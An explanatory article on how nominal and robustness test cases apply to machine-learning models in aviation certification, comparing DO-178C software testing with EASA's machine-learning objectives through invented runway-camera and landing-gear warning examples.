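# Nominal and robustness test cases for machine-learning models in aviation certification

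## Certification evidence and the two kinds of test case

Aviation certification is the process by which a public authority decides whether the design of an aircraft or its equipment meets the safety rules. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The applicant, the company that wants the approval, must prove that the design complies, and much of the evidence comes from testing. Nominal test cases use the kind of input that a system meets in its intended operation, while robustness test cases use noisy, adverse, unfamiliar or deliberately hostile input.

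The distinction between nominal and robustness cases is older than machine learning. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is an advisory circular on one accepted way to satisfy the American rule for equipment on large aeroplanes. It lists conditions an applicant must cover, including the whole normal operating envelope, changes to that envelope under abnormal and emergency procedures, and outside conditions such as turbulence, lightning and precipitation. Existing standards and precedent determine how severe those outside conditions must be, but there is far less precedent for learned models.

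Machine learning also removes the traceability that supports both kinds of test in conventional software. Existing assurance processes need behaviour that engineers have specified explicitly and can trace down to source code, as Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) pointed out in *Final Report AFE 87*, written for a consortium of manufacturers and agencies. A learned model's behaviour comes from data rather than from instructions, as in a classical program, and Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, treat this as one of the basic differences for certification. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of slides from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) notes that, as a result, no layer, neuron or weight stands for a design choice that an engineer could trace back to a requirement. An inspector cannot tell from the weights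 why the model will work in fog, so more of the argument has to rest on data and tests.

### From hazard to assurance level

An applicant starts with the aircraft rather than its software. Safety engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail, and assign each failure's effect to one of five classes. The FAA links these classes to probabilities. The letters in the last column are the development assurance levels (DALs), which come from the industry's development standards.

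| Failure class | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less, and never from a single failure | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
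| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour amounts to one occurrence in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying, which is too rare to observe in a test campaign. Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware by combining the failure rates of independent parts, but a mistake in a requirement or a design has no such failure rate. Engineers traditionally looked for these mistakes with exhaustive tests, which the FAA still regards as suitable for simple systems. In a complex system, they may be unable to list all the states, or the number of tests may be impractical. The applicant can then use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation.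 The severity of a possible failure determines how rigorous this work must be, and the development assurance level (DAL) is the grade of that rigour rather than a measurement of how often the software fails.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) traces the assurance level from the system to its parts. System requirements pass to individual software and hardware items, each with its own standard, such as DO-178C for software and DO-254 for complex electronics. The paper's example is a neural network that uses a device's current and voltage to identify which lamp or other device is connected to an aircraft computer. The same technique serves emergency lighting at DAL A and cabin lighting at DAL D. Loss of the emergency function is hazardous, but if detection fails completely in the cabin system, the loss of that function doesn't affect safety because the emergency lights suffice.

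Their hazard list also rates wrong answers by severity, whereas a plain accuracy figure counts them all equally. Confusing one lamp colour with another has no safety effect. Reporting a healthy lamp as broken is minor, and reporting a broken lamp as healthy is major. Mistaking some other device for a lamp and driving it accordingly is catastrophic, because it could start a fire.

The evidence an applicant must provide depends on the level. At DAL D, Cofer proposes treating a learned model as a black box. The applicant would test it against its requirements and perhaps also supply its operating domain, its data sets and a description of its basic architecture. For a small network with a few well-defined numerical inputs, he thinks approval is possible up to DAL A, but with far more evidence, including a full account of the data and a justification that training introduced no unintended behaviour.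 These are one engineer's suggestions for first steps, not an authority's rules. EASA's concept paper on machine learning was more cautious. In its second issue, which the trade publication AIN (2024) reported in March 2024, the agency would initially accept supervised learning only where the machine-learning part contained no item at level A or B.

### What the applicant hands over

Certification evidence consists of requirements, test cases and results, with analysis connecting them. For a model that locates a runway in camera images, a requirement might set the largest acceptable error in the runway's position and the share of images on which the model must stay within that error. A test case specifies an input, the conditions and the expected result before anyone runs the test. The result is the measured output and whether the test passed.

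Analysis covers what test results alone cannot. Engineers use it to confirm that every requirement has tests, to argue that the inputs they tried represent the many they did not, and to update the hazard assessment with measured error rates. The FAA accepts tests, analysis or both as proof that equipment works in its approved conditions. It also accepts service experience from other aeroplanes where the comparison is valid, but a new kind of model seldom has such experience. Even for conventional systems, meeting the probability figures gives the agency some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough.

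### A frozen model, three data sets and a stated domain

In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples with known answers, called labels. For the runway camera, the examples are pictures in which people or instruments have marked the runway. A cost function measures how far the model's output is from the label, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that distance. Delseny and colleagues list three possible sources of error in this procedure. The chosen family of functions may not contain the true relation between picture and runway, the training examples are only a sample of all possible pictures, and the optimisation may settle in a local minimum. A larger training set mainly reduces the sampling error.

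Training stops before approval, and the model's parameters then stay fixed. EASA limits its guidance to these frozen models and excludes learning in service, a restriction that Redman and colleagues had expected for the first uses in commercial aviation. Engineers can therefore test a model that no longer learns, but they usually convert it into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, so there are two versions to which the tests could apply. They have to show that the conversion preserved the trained model's properties.

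Developers divide their data into three sets. They use the training data set to establish the model's behaviour and the validation data set to choose settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate. (In aircraft engineering, "validation" ordinarily means checking that the requirements are correct and complete.) They keep the test data set separate from both and use it to verify the finished model. If the model does badly on the test set and the developers go back to improve it, EASA warns that they may need a new, independent test set, because the old one has by then influenced the design. Data sets can also lack independence even when they share no files. For example, two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart on the same approach are almost identical, so a model trained on one and tested on the other is practically being tested on its training data.

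The operational design domain (ODD) defines the conditions that all these data must come from. It sets out the operating parameters of the machine-learning part, the range and distribution of each, and how they depend on one another. For the camera, the parameters could be distance, height, visibility and the angle of the sun. Dependence matters because a distance of five kilometres is reasonable on a clear day but pointless when visibility is two kilometres. EASA uses the term "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system, and the ODD describes them in more detail for the learned part.

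### One runway camera, five kinds of case

A picture of a runway taken in clear daylight from an ordinary approach path is a nominal case. The model should give the runway's position within the required error, and testers measure its success rate over many such pictures. EASA limits nominal data to points inside the operational design domain (ODD) and excludes edge cases, corner cases, mathematically ill-behaved points and records that fall inside the domain only because of a data error, such as a temperature in the wrong unit.

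Add a little sensor noise to the same picture and it becomes a perturbation case. The tester now compares the output with the output for the clean picture. EASA calls the property under test stability and writes it as

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

where x is the clean picture, x′ the noisy one and f the model. The number δ bounds the change in the input, and ε bounds the acceptable change in the output. The true position of the runway does not occur in the formula. A model that places the runway a hundred metres too far left in both pictures is perfectly stable, so a perturbation test has value only alongside a test of correctness.

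An image of a runway in fog is an adverse-condition case if the ODD includes fog of that density. The model must still perform its function, and the expected result is again the runway's position, within the error that the requirements permit in fog. If visibility is the lowest the ODD allows, the image is also an edge case, and if the sun is at its lowest permitted angle as well, it is a corner case. EASA uses these terms for rare values rather than limits, and a value at a limit may be common. For example, a runway at sea level may be at the bottom of the permitted elevation range and still be among the most common in the data.

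A case is out of domain if, for example, the fog is thicker than the ODD permits or the camera points at a motorway. The system should detect the problem and go to a safe fallback, because a confident runway position may be the most dangerous output. EASA distinguishes two kinds of out-of-domain input. An outlier is outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. A novelty is within the range of every ODD parameter but still does not belong, because the ODD lacks the parameter that would have excluded it. For example, if the ODD has no parameter for dirt on the lens, a monitor that checks only the listed ranges will catch the thick fog but miss the dirt.

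For an adversarial case, a tester or a search program alters the picture until the model misplaces the runway. Testers use that picture because the model fails on it, however unlikely it may be in service. Someone might also stage such an input on purpose. EASA gives the example of images projected onto a runway that lead a landing aid to warn the pilot of an object there. The search can stay within the same small δ as a noise test, but it looks for the worst point in the neighbourhood of a picture, while random noise only samples that neighbourhood. A model can therefore pass a thousand noise tests and fail the search. But the search doesn't show how often a failure would occur in service, so testers can't enter the failure directly into a calculation of failures per flight hour.

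### What different documents mean by robustness

Official and industry documents do not share this vocabulary, and "robustness" shifts most.

| Document | Its term | Inputs concerned | Nearest case types |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, the standard for airborne software | Robustness | Abnormal inputs | Robustness cases for conventional code |
| EASA's concept paper | Robustness in adverse conditions, with stability separate | Ill-behaved points, edge and corner cases, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs | Adverse-condition, out-of-domain and adversarial cases |
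| Cofer's slides | Robustness, with stability and generalisation separate | Inputs near the boundary of the ODD | Edge and corner cases |
| The FAA's list for machine learning | Sensitivity | Going by the ordinary sense of the word, changes in the input | Perturbation cases |

These differences can mislead a reader who compares test reports. A developer who has tested only the boundary of the ODD can correctly report robustness in Cofer's sense without having tried any adversarial images, which EASA's sense includes. Both schemes class sensor noise under stability, but a test with sensor noise is a robustness case in the umbrella sense. EASA's "adverse conditions" are also much broader than the adverse-condition case defined above, which stays inside the ODD.

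EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. Cofer describes it as the model's behaviour between its training points, inside the ODD. Under either definition it belongs with nominal testing, although EASA's broadest definition of robustness also includes it.

### Why one result cannot stand in for the other

EASA wants data sets to be both representative, matching the proportions of real operation, and complete, covering the whole ODD. These requirements favor different mixes of data. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of pictures in service show fog. A model that finds the runway in 99.5% of clear pictures but only half of the foggy ones scores 99.0% on a representative test set. That score is accurate, but it doesn't show how poorly the model performs in fog. A representative set of a thousand pictures would include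 only ten with fog, too few to measure its success rate there reliably.

A Boeing collision-avoidance network shows that correct behaviour in one encounter is poor evidence about another, even a similar and more urgent one. Cofer reports examining the network with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev, using Marabou, a program that checks whether stated properties of a neural network hold. When both aircraft flew in the same direction and were less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as intended. With an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, it did not turn away. The slides give no average score for the network, so they don't show how well such a score would have hidden the fault.

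Testing only on hard cases can also mislead. Suppose a second camera model finds the runway in 95% of foggy pictures and 90% of clear ones. On a test set made up entirely of foggy pictures, it would look far better than the first model, even though it misses the runway in one clear picture out of ten. A learned function that handles hard cases well may still fail on easy ones, particularly if the developers tuned it on hard cases. An applicant therefore has to decide how many cases of each kind to run, what pass mark each kind needs, and what to do when a change to the model improves one result and worsens the other.

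## Conventional software under DO-178C

RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, in 2011. The standard consists mainly of objectives, which are conditions that a developer must show the software, or the work done on it, meets. *DO-178C Guidance*, from the test-tool supplier Rapita Systems, lists 71 objectives at DAL A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E.

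The distinction between normal-range and robustness tests comes from two DO-178C objectives. The executable object code, the program in the form that the aircraft's computer runs, must comply with its requirements and be robust with them. Normal-range tests provide evidence of compliance, and robustness tests show how the program responds to abnormal inputs and conditions.

Nominal and robustness tests both start from a written requirement. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, some developers treated robustness tests as additions to requirements-based tests. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a comparison of the two editions, DO-178C does not allow this interpretation. A requirement must therefore state the correct response to a bad input before anyone tests it, and defensive programming does not replace that requirement.

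*George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* describes two layers of software requirements. High-level requirements specify how the software should behave at its boundary with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them.

### A warning for landing gear left up

Take an invented function that warns the pilot when the landing gear is still up below 500 ft. It runs ten times a second. In each run it receives the gear position and the height above ground in whole feet, with the time of the measurement. Its high-level requirements are:

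- **R1:** The warning comes on when the gear has been up and the height below 500 ft for ten consecutive runs. It goes off in the first run in which either condition no longer holds.
- **R2:** Heights from 0 to 2,500 ft are valid. A reading more than half a second old is stale.
- **R3:** If the height is invalid or stale, the gear signal is unreadable, or a run takes longer than a tenth of a second, the function turns the warning off, resets its count to zero and displays a message that the warning is unavailable.
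- **R4:** After a fault clears or power returns, the function must count ten new runs before it can warn.

### Normal-range cases

Testers cannot try every combination of height, gear position and history, so they divide the inputs into equivalence classes and test a representative of each. DO-178C defines these classes so that a test of one value is equivalent to a test of any other value in the same class. In *Equivalence Class Testing*, written for the US Navy, Cantone (2020) explains that the classes must cover all the inputs without overlapping, and that such a division comes from an equivalence relation. Every input is related to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if *a* is related to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* is related to *c*. Cantone suggests "takes the same path through the code" as a suitable relation, which lets one input on a path stand for all the others on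 it.

The landing-gear function shows a weakness in this reading. If the programmer writes "height at or below 500" where the requirement has "below 500", heights of 300 and 500 ft take the same path, but only 300 ft should produce a warning. A tester who picks 300 ft to represent the class will pass the faulty program.

DO-178C's normal-range tests include boundary values as well as valid equivalence classes. If a condition should hold only below 500 ft, a test at 500 ft catches code that uses "at or below 500", and a test at 499 ft catches code that uses "below 499". A test at 501 ft adds less, because any threshold high enough to fail there also fails at 500.

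Functions that depend on time need repeated runs, since a single run cannot show whether a filter, a delay or a count works. Functions with distinct states need a test for each state change that occurs in normal operation. The gear function can be silent, warning or unavailable, and in normal flight it moves only between silent and warning.

| Input | Purpose | Traces to | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
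| Gear up, 300 ft, ten runs | Class below the threshold | R1 | Warning on at the tenth run |
| Gear down, 300 ft, ten runs | Class with the gear down | R1 | No warning |
| Gear up, 1,500 ft, ten runs | Class above the threshold | R1 | No warning |
| Gear up, 499 ft, ten runs | Boundary value | R1 | Warning on at the tenth run |
| Gear up, 500 ft, ten runs | Boundary value | R1 | No warning |
| Gear up, 501 ft, ten runs | Boundary value | R1 | No warning |
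| Gear up, 0 ft, ten runs | Lower limit of valid heights | R1, R2 | Warning on at the tenth run, no message |
| Gear up, 2,500 ft, ten runs | Upper limit of valid heights | R1, R2 | No warning, no message |
| Gear up, 499 ft for nine runs, then 500 ft | Behaviour over time | R1 | No warning in any run |
| Warning on, then gear down | Normal change of state | R1 | Warning off in the next run |

### Robustness cases

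Robustness tests use equivalence classes of invalid values, such as heights below zero. The requirements determine which values are invalid. Some radio altimeters read a few feet below zero when the aircraft is on the ground. If this aircraft had such an altimeter, R2 would have to accept small negative heights, and a test at −5 ft would become a normal-range case.

Other robustness tests concern conditions rather than values. Testers start the software abnormally, for example after a brief loss of power in flight. They corrupt the data from other equipment, make a run exceed its time frame, and push counters towards the largest number the memory can hold. They also try to force state changes that the requirements forbid.

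| Input or condition | Purpose | Traces to | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear up, −40 ft | Invalid value | R2, R3 | No warning, message shown |
| Gear up, 2,501 ft | Invalid value just outside the range | R2, R3 | No warning, message shown |
| Gear up, 300 ft, reading 0.6 seconds old | Stale reading | R2, R3 | No warning, message shown |
| Gear signal neither "up" nor "down" | Corrupted incoming data | R3 | No warning, message shown |
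| Power returns at 300 ft with the gear up | Abnormal start-up | R4 | Warning on at the tenth run, not before |
| A run lasts longer than a tenth of a second | Exceeded time frame | R3 | No warning, message shown |
| Gear up, 300 ft, for 300 runs | Overflow | R1 | Warning on from the tenth run to the last |
| Gear up, 300 ft, as soon as a fault clears | Forbidden jump from unavailable to warning | R4 | Warning on at the tenth good run, not before |

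The stale reading of 300 ft is the same value that represents a normal class in the first table, and only its age makes it unusable. The overflow case also looks ordinary, but if the programmer stores the count in eight bits, it returns to zero on the run after it reaches 255. The warning would then stop after about 26 seconds with the gear still up.

A program can pass all these tests and still be unsafe because a requirement is wrong. R3 silences an active warning if the altimeter fails at 200 ft, and a safety engineer might well prefer to keep it sounding. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C for the FAA in *Explicate ’78*. They found that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to supply sound requirements and assign the right software level, so a developer who follows the standard may correctly implement a bad requirement.

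### Which objectives apply at level D

DO-178C's Table A-6 lists the objectives for testing the executable code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) reproduces the table's contents by level. "Independent" here means that someone other than the developer must do the verification.

| The executable code … | A | B | C | D |
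|---|---|---|---|---|
| complies with high-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| is robust with high-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| complies with low-level requirements | Independent | Independent | Yes | No |
| is robust with low-level requirements | Independent | Yes | Yes | No |
| is compatible with the target computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Secondary guides disagree about whether level D requires robustness testing. Rapita Systems places it at level C and above, which contradicts the second row. Rapita's statement may come from the robustness objective for low-level requirements, which begins at level C. Holloway and Graydon, like Dmitriev and colleagues, read Table A-6 as having identical objectives at levels C and D for connecting the code with high-level requirements. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a group that discusses questions about the standard,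 similarly wrote in a EUROCAE paper that developers at every level from A to D should use requirements-based tests to assure that requirements are "correctly implemented and robustly verified".

A level D developer of the gear function still has to test the negative altitude and the stale reading, because R2 and R3 are high-level requirements. The size of the counter would normally belong in low-level requirements, and no level D objective requires a test of it, although a test of R1 would still expose the overflow if it ran long enough.

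From level C upwards, developers also measure structural coverage, which is how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. At level C, every statement must run at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision to come out both true and false. At level A, tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. The first three cases in the normal-range table are enough to meet this criterion for the decision "gear up and height below 500 ft". The warning appears in the first case, and changing either the gear position or the height alone removes it.

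Only requirements-based tests count towards structural coverage, so a gap in coverage can mean that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. None of the normal-range cases runs the lines that handle a stale reading, so if the testers forgot the robustness cases, the coverage report would show those lines as unexecuted. The developer would then have to find out which of the three was the cause.

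### What fails for a neural network

The code of a typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input. As Dmitriev and colleagues put it, the control flow is very simple and the behaviour is in the weights. A tester who knows that two inputs take the same path therefore knows very little about whether the network treats them alike. One test is clearly not enough for the whole network, but Cantone's relation implies that it is, because all inputs take the same path and so form a single equivalence class.

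Similarity between inputs cannot replace the code path as a way to divide them into classes either. In Cantone's example, two numbers are related if they differ by at most 2. Then 3 is related to 5, and 5 to 7, but 3 is not related to 7, so the relation doesn't divide the numbers into classes. Similarly, a long series of tiny changes can turn a picture of a clear runway into one of a runway hidden by fog, with no natural place to draw a line between classes.

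Testers could group inputs into true equivalence classes by which neurons are active, at least in networks whose neurons output either zero or a positive number. But 300 such neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns of activity, and the output can still vary among inputs that share a pattern.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from helicopter and avionics makers, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a trained model's outputs are not random and that it responds consistently to similar inputs. This fairly describes a model's usual behaviour, but an equivalence class needs a guarantee for every member. If a developer replaced the comparison in the gear function with a trained network, correct warnings at 300 and 499 ft would not prove that it also warned at 420 ft.

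Structural coverage fails for a related reason. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input did so. Developers can still meet the coverage objective, but they learn almost nothing from doing so. The coverage report for the gear function shows gaps if developers forget the stale-data tests, but the report for a vision network shows no gap if nobody has tested it in fog, because the same code and weights process both clear and foggy pictures.

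Choosing invalid values is also much harder for images. A height of −40 ft is invalid by itself, but each pixel in an ordinary grey-scale picture is a whole number from 0 to 255, all of which are valid. A picture of a motorway contains no invalid pixels, although it is useless to a system that looks for runways. Testers can still list faults in the delivery of the picture, such as a missing frame, a wrong image size or an old time stamp, and test them as they would for the gear function. For the scene itself, they need another way to decide what counts as abnormal.

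### What carries over

DO-178C separates its objectives from the activities that usually satisfy them, and Holloway and Graydon note that an applicant may adopt different activities if the authority approves. Dividing inputs into equivalence classes is an activity, so the developer of a learned model can propose another way to choose robustness cases. The developer must still provide evidence of robustness with high-level requirements, because that is an objective.

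Such a proposal is hard to judge, though, because an authority comparing a new method with an old one often has no written account of what the old one was meant to achieve. Holloway and Graydon found that neither the standard nor its supporting material explains why many of the objectives are sufficient for their purpose. The committee members who wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less about why.

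Testers can still define the expected result in advance; for a runway picture, it is the label. But while a missing warning at 499 ft in the gear function is a defect that the developer must find and correct, a vision model whose requirement permits a certain error rate can fail on some pictures and still comply.

Developers can trace each requirement to its test cases, each test case to its test procedure, and each procedure to its results without examining the model's weights, but they cannot trace a requirement to the weights that fulfil it. Dmitriev and colleagues avoid this problem at level D by treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, for which level D has no objectives, and writing the high-level requirements in ordinary text. They conclude that developers can meet every applicable level D objective, including robustness, with traditional tests. Their argument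 holds for traceability but is weaker for robustness, because they don't explain how to choose abnormal inputs for a model that processes images. From level C upwards, the objectives for low-level requirements apply, so this approach no longer avoids the problem.

DO-178C gives separate credit for compliance and robustness regardless of how the software works internally. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the argument that the code satisfies its high-level requirements needs both as premises, and each premise needs its own support from test cases, results and trace data.

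## What EASA's guidance asks of each kind of test

EASA's machine-learning guidance of March 2024, Concept Paper Issue 02, splits what DO-178C's compliance and robustness objectives cover into narrower objectives. Five objectives cover tests of the trained model, and four of these have counterparts for the converted model that runs on the aircraft. In the objectives' codes, LM stands for learning management and IMP for implementation.

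| Trained model | What the applicant should do | Main case types | Installed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-09 | Measure performance on the test data set | Nominal | IMP-08 |
| LM-10 | Test behaviour against the requirements | Any type that a requirement covers | IMP-11 |
| LM-12 | Verify stability across the whole ODD | Perturbation | IMP-09 |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Adverse-condition, out-of-domain, adversarial | IMP-10 |
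| LM-14 | Check the generalisation bounds on the test data set | Nominal | None |

Below most objectives, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", a method it expects to accept. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. This is slightly overstated for the test objectives, because their means of compliance name kinds of input to try, but it is fair about pass marks, since these objectives contain no numerical ones.

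### Performance on typical input

For LM-09, the applicant runs the finished model on the test data set and feeds the measured performance back to the safety assessment. Suppose the safety engineers assumed that the runway camera misplaces the runway in at most one picture in 1,000, but in the test it does so in one in 400. Either they have to revise the assessment or the developer has to improve the model.

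LM-12 and LM-13 contain no similar instruction. They require an applicant to perform and document the stability and robustness tests, but an applicant who read them literally could still use only nominal error rates in the hazard assessment. EASA probably doesn't intend this, because a separate objective, SA-01, requires the safety assessment to address whatever is specific to machine learning. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment.

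LM-10 most closely resembles a DO-178C test. The applicant writes test cases from the requirements, then confirms by analysis that every requirement has at least one. These tests need not be nominal, because a requirement can cover fog as well as clear daylight.

LM-14 depends on an earlier objective, LM-04, under which the applicant states how far performance in service could differ from performance in development. EASA defines the generalisation gap as

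G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the model's error on its training data and E_out its expected error in operation. A generalisation bound is a statement of the form "G is smaller than g, with probability greater than 1 − p". The applicant chooses the tolerated gap g and the tolerated chance p of being wrong. One classical bound, from statistical learning theory, is

G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/p)) / N]

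where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the chosen family of models can label in every possible way. More data tightens the bound and a more flexible family of models loosens it.

The formula gives only a weak guarantee for a large network. In an invented example with d = 1 million, a million training pictures and p = 1%, the bound is 0.83, which means only that the error rate in service will be within 83 percentage points of the error rate in training. To reduce the bound to one percentage point, the developer would need about 124 billion pictures. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data. It points to other bounds that applicants can calculate from test results. These don't depend on the model's complexity, but they need a large test data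 set as well as the training data.

Either way, the bound assumes that the data and the inputs met in operation come from the same input space. It supports the claim that the runway camera will keep performing on the kind of picture it was designed for, but not a claim about how it would perform on pictures of a motorway.

### Stability and robustness

LM-12 concerns input fluctuations that the applicant can anticipate in operation, such as sensor noise. EASA asks applicants to test for these throughout the ODD, on nominal cases as well as on edge cases, corner cases and singular points (mathematically ill-behaved inputs). For example, adding noise to the clear daylight picture that counted as a nominal case under LM-09 produces a perturbation case for LM-12.

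Adding noise only to ordinary images isn't enough, because the same noise may have very different effects on different images. It might move the estimated runway position by two metres in clear daylight and by forty metres when the sun is at its lowest permitted angle. EASA also wants the size of the perturbation to be representative of the ODD, so a tester can't choose noise fainter than the camera ever produces.

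The similarly named LM-11 covers the stability of the learning algorithm. The developer changes part of the training data, or the random values that training starts from, and checks how much the resulting model changes. A small change is evidence that the training process is repeatable, but this result doesn't replace noise tests on the model that the applicant wants approved.

LM-13 covers snow, fog and other difficult conditions inside the ODD, along with singular points, edge cases and corner cases. EASA also includes out-of-domain and adversarial cases. Edge and corner cases come under both LM-12 and LM-13, but the tests differ. To test stability under LM-12, the tester adds noise to a corner case and checks whether the output changes. For robustness under LM-13, the model's output for the corner case itself has to be good enough.

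EASA describes adversarial cases as cases "not based on the requirements" that may still affect the expected behaviour. Unlike these cases, a robustness test under DO-178C starts from a written requirement with a written correct response. Without a requirement, the tester has no predefined expected result to check an adversarial case against.

### What counts as a pass

Under LM-02, the applicant sets metrics and acceptable levels for stability and robustness when planning the training. EASA expects these levels to depend on the use. Its objectives are compatible with three acceptable outcomes of a robustness case, although it doesn't list them. The model can maintain its required performance, it can maintain a lower performance stated in the requirements, or the system can detect the condition and switch to a fallback.

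Required performance is the obvious standard for an edge case at the limit of the ODD, since the applicant has declared that the model works there. Requirements could also set a lower standard for some conditions, such as a maximum position error of 60 metres in fog but 30 metres in clear weather, if a safety assessment has shown that 60 metres is tolerable. EASA doesn't describe such graded requirements, and the option follows only from the applicant's freedom to set acceptable levels. The limit for fog has to be in the requirements before the test, or a developer could excuse any bad result as degraded performance.

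EASA's guidance supports detection more firmly. It asks for requirements on detecting out-of-domain input (DA-02) and for a system that can monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified ranges and distribution (EXP-05). In two further objectives, it asks for monitoring of the outputs and of the model's confidence in them. Where the remaining risk calls for extra protection, EASA's examples are to disable the learned function and recover through a traditional backup, or to let the user switch the function off. LM-13 itself does not make detection the expected result of an out-of-domain test, though that is a natural inference.

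| Case type | Input for the runway camera | Expected result | Claim that a pass supports | Where the criterion comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Clear daylight picture from the test data set | Position within the required error, at the required success rate | The model does its job in typical operation | EASA (LM-09); the applicant sets the figures |
| Perturbation | Any picture inside the ODD, ordinary or difficult, with sensor noise | Output moves by no more than a stated amount | Anticipated noise does not upset the output | EASA (LM-02, LM-12); the applicant sets the figures |
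| Adverse-condition | Runway in fog or snow that the ODD permits | Required performance, or a lower performance stated for that condition | The model still does its job in difficult permitted conditions | EASA for an acceptable level (LM-02, LM-13); inferred for a separate, lower one |
| Out-of-domain | A motorway, or fog thicker than the ODD permits | Detection and a safe fallback | The system does not rely on the model where nobody has shown that it works | EASA for the ability to detect (DA-02, EXP-05); inferred as the pass criterion under LM-13 |
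| Adversarial | Picture that a search program alters to cause a failure | No failure within a stated size of change, or detection | The search found no failure within its limits | Inferred; EASA asks for the cases without a pass criterion |

When an adversarial search makes the model fail, the applicant's response should depend on what change to the input caused the failure. If the altered image differs from a real one by no more than the camera's noise, the model has also failed its stability requirement, and the applicant cannot dismiss the failure as a security problem. If the failure requires someone with a projector beside the runway, the applicant has to assess how likely an attack is and what would stop it. EASA does not make this distinction, but without it every failure found by a search would count as equally serious.

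Detection also needs nominal tests, which run the monitor on ordinary pictures. A monitor that rejected every picture would pass every out-of-domain case but make the landing aid useless. If the camera takes ten pictures a second during a two-minute approach, and the monitor wrongly rejects one ordinary picture in 1,000, it will raise more than one false alarm per approach on average. The requirements therefore need one limit for missed detections and another for false alarms.

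EASA intends a fallback to compensate for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, and does not allow it to make up for an incomplete safety assessment. The fallback may also have to be independent of the learned part. If both use the same camera, for example, dirt on the lens could disable them together.

### The same tests on the installed model

Converting a trained model to run on the aircraft's computer can change its arithmetic, so the converted version, which EASA calls the inference model, may not perform as well. Its performance on the test data set is also fed back to the safety assessment, and the applicant has to explain any difference between its metrics and those used for the trained model.

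EASA *recommends* requirements-based testing for the trained model under LM-10, but calls it *necessary* at this stage, under IMP-11. It also names two test environments. In the first, the learned part runs on its target computer. In the second, it runs inside its subsystem with representative connections to the rest of the aircraft, including the sensors that feed it. A late image or a dropped frame may appear only in the second.

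IMP-09 repeats the guidance on stability tests almost word for word. IMP-10 repeats the robustness tests with edge, corner and out-of-domain cases, but does not mention adversarial ones. This omission could matter for a model with little margin. For example, a search of the trained model might find a largest shift of 9.8 metres in the runway position, against a limit of 10 metres. If lower-precision arithmetic changes each output by up to half a metre, the difference between two outputs can change by up to a metre, so the worst shift could reach 10.8 metres.

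IMP-06 partly closes the gap. Under it, the applicant lists the properties that the model should keep and verifies that conversion has not damaged them. EASA expects this verification to need specific methods, such as formal methods. If the list includes resistance to adversarial changes, the applicant has to show that the installed model still has it. EASA doesn't prescribe what goes in the list, so a cautious applicant would rerun the search on the installed model.

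The applicant does not need a separate analysis of the differences between the training computer and the target computer if it does all the verification of the model's properties on the target. Verifying a large vision model this way may be slow, and the hardware can also cause problems. EASA notes that existing hardware guidance does not account for features of graphics processors such as non-deterministic pipelining.

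### Real pictures, synthetic pictures and failed cases

Ideally, the test data set consists of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. EASA gives the example of data at or beyond the limit of the flight envelope, which is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which the aircraft may fly. Flying outside that range to collect real images of a runway would be unsafe.

EASA does not explain in that passage why it prefers real data, but two entries in its list of data errors suggest reasons. One covers errors that arise when developers and operators use different cameras, and the other covers errors from collecting data from a single source. A simulator has both problems, because its virtual camera lacks some defects of the real one and all its fog comes from the same program. A model trained and tested on fog from the same simulator can pass by learning how that simulator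 draws fog.

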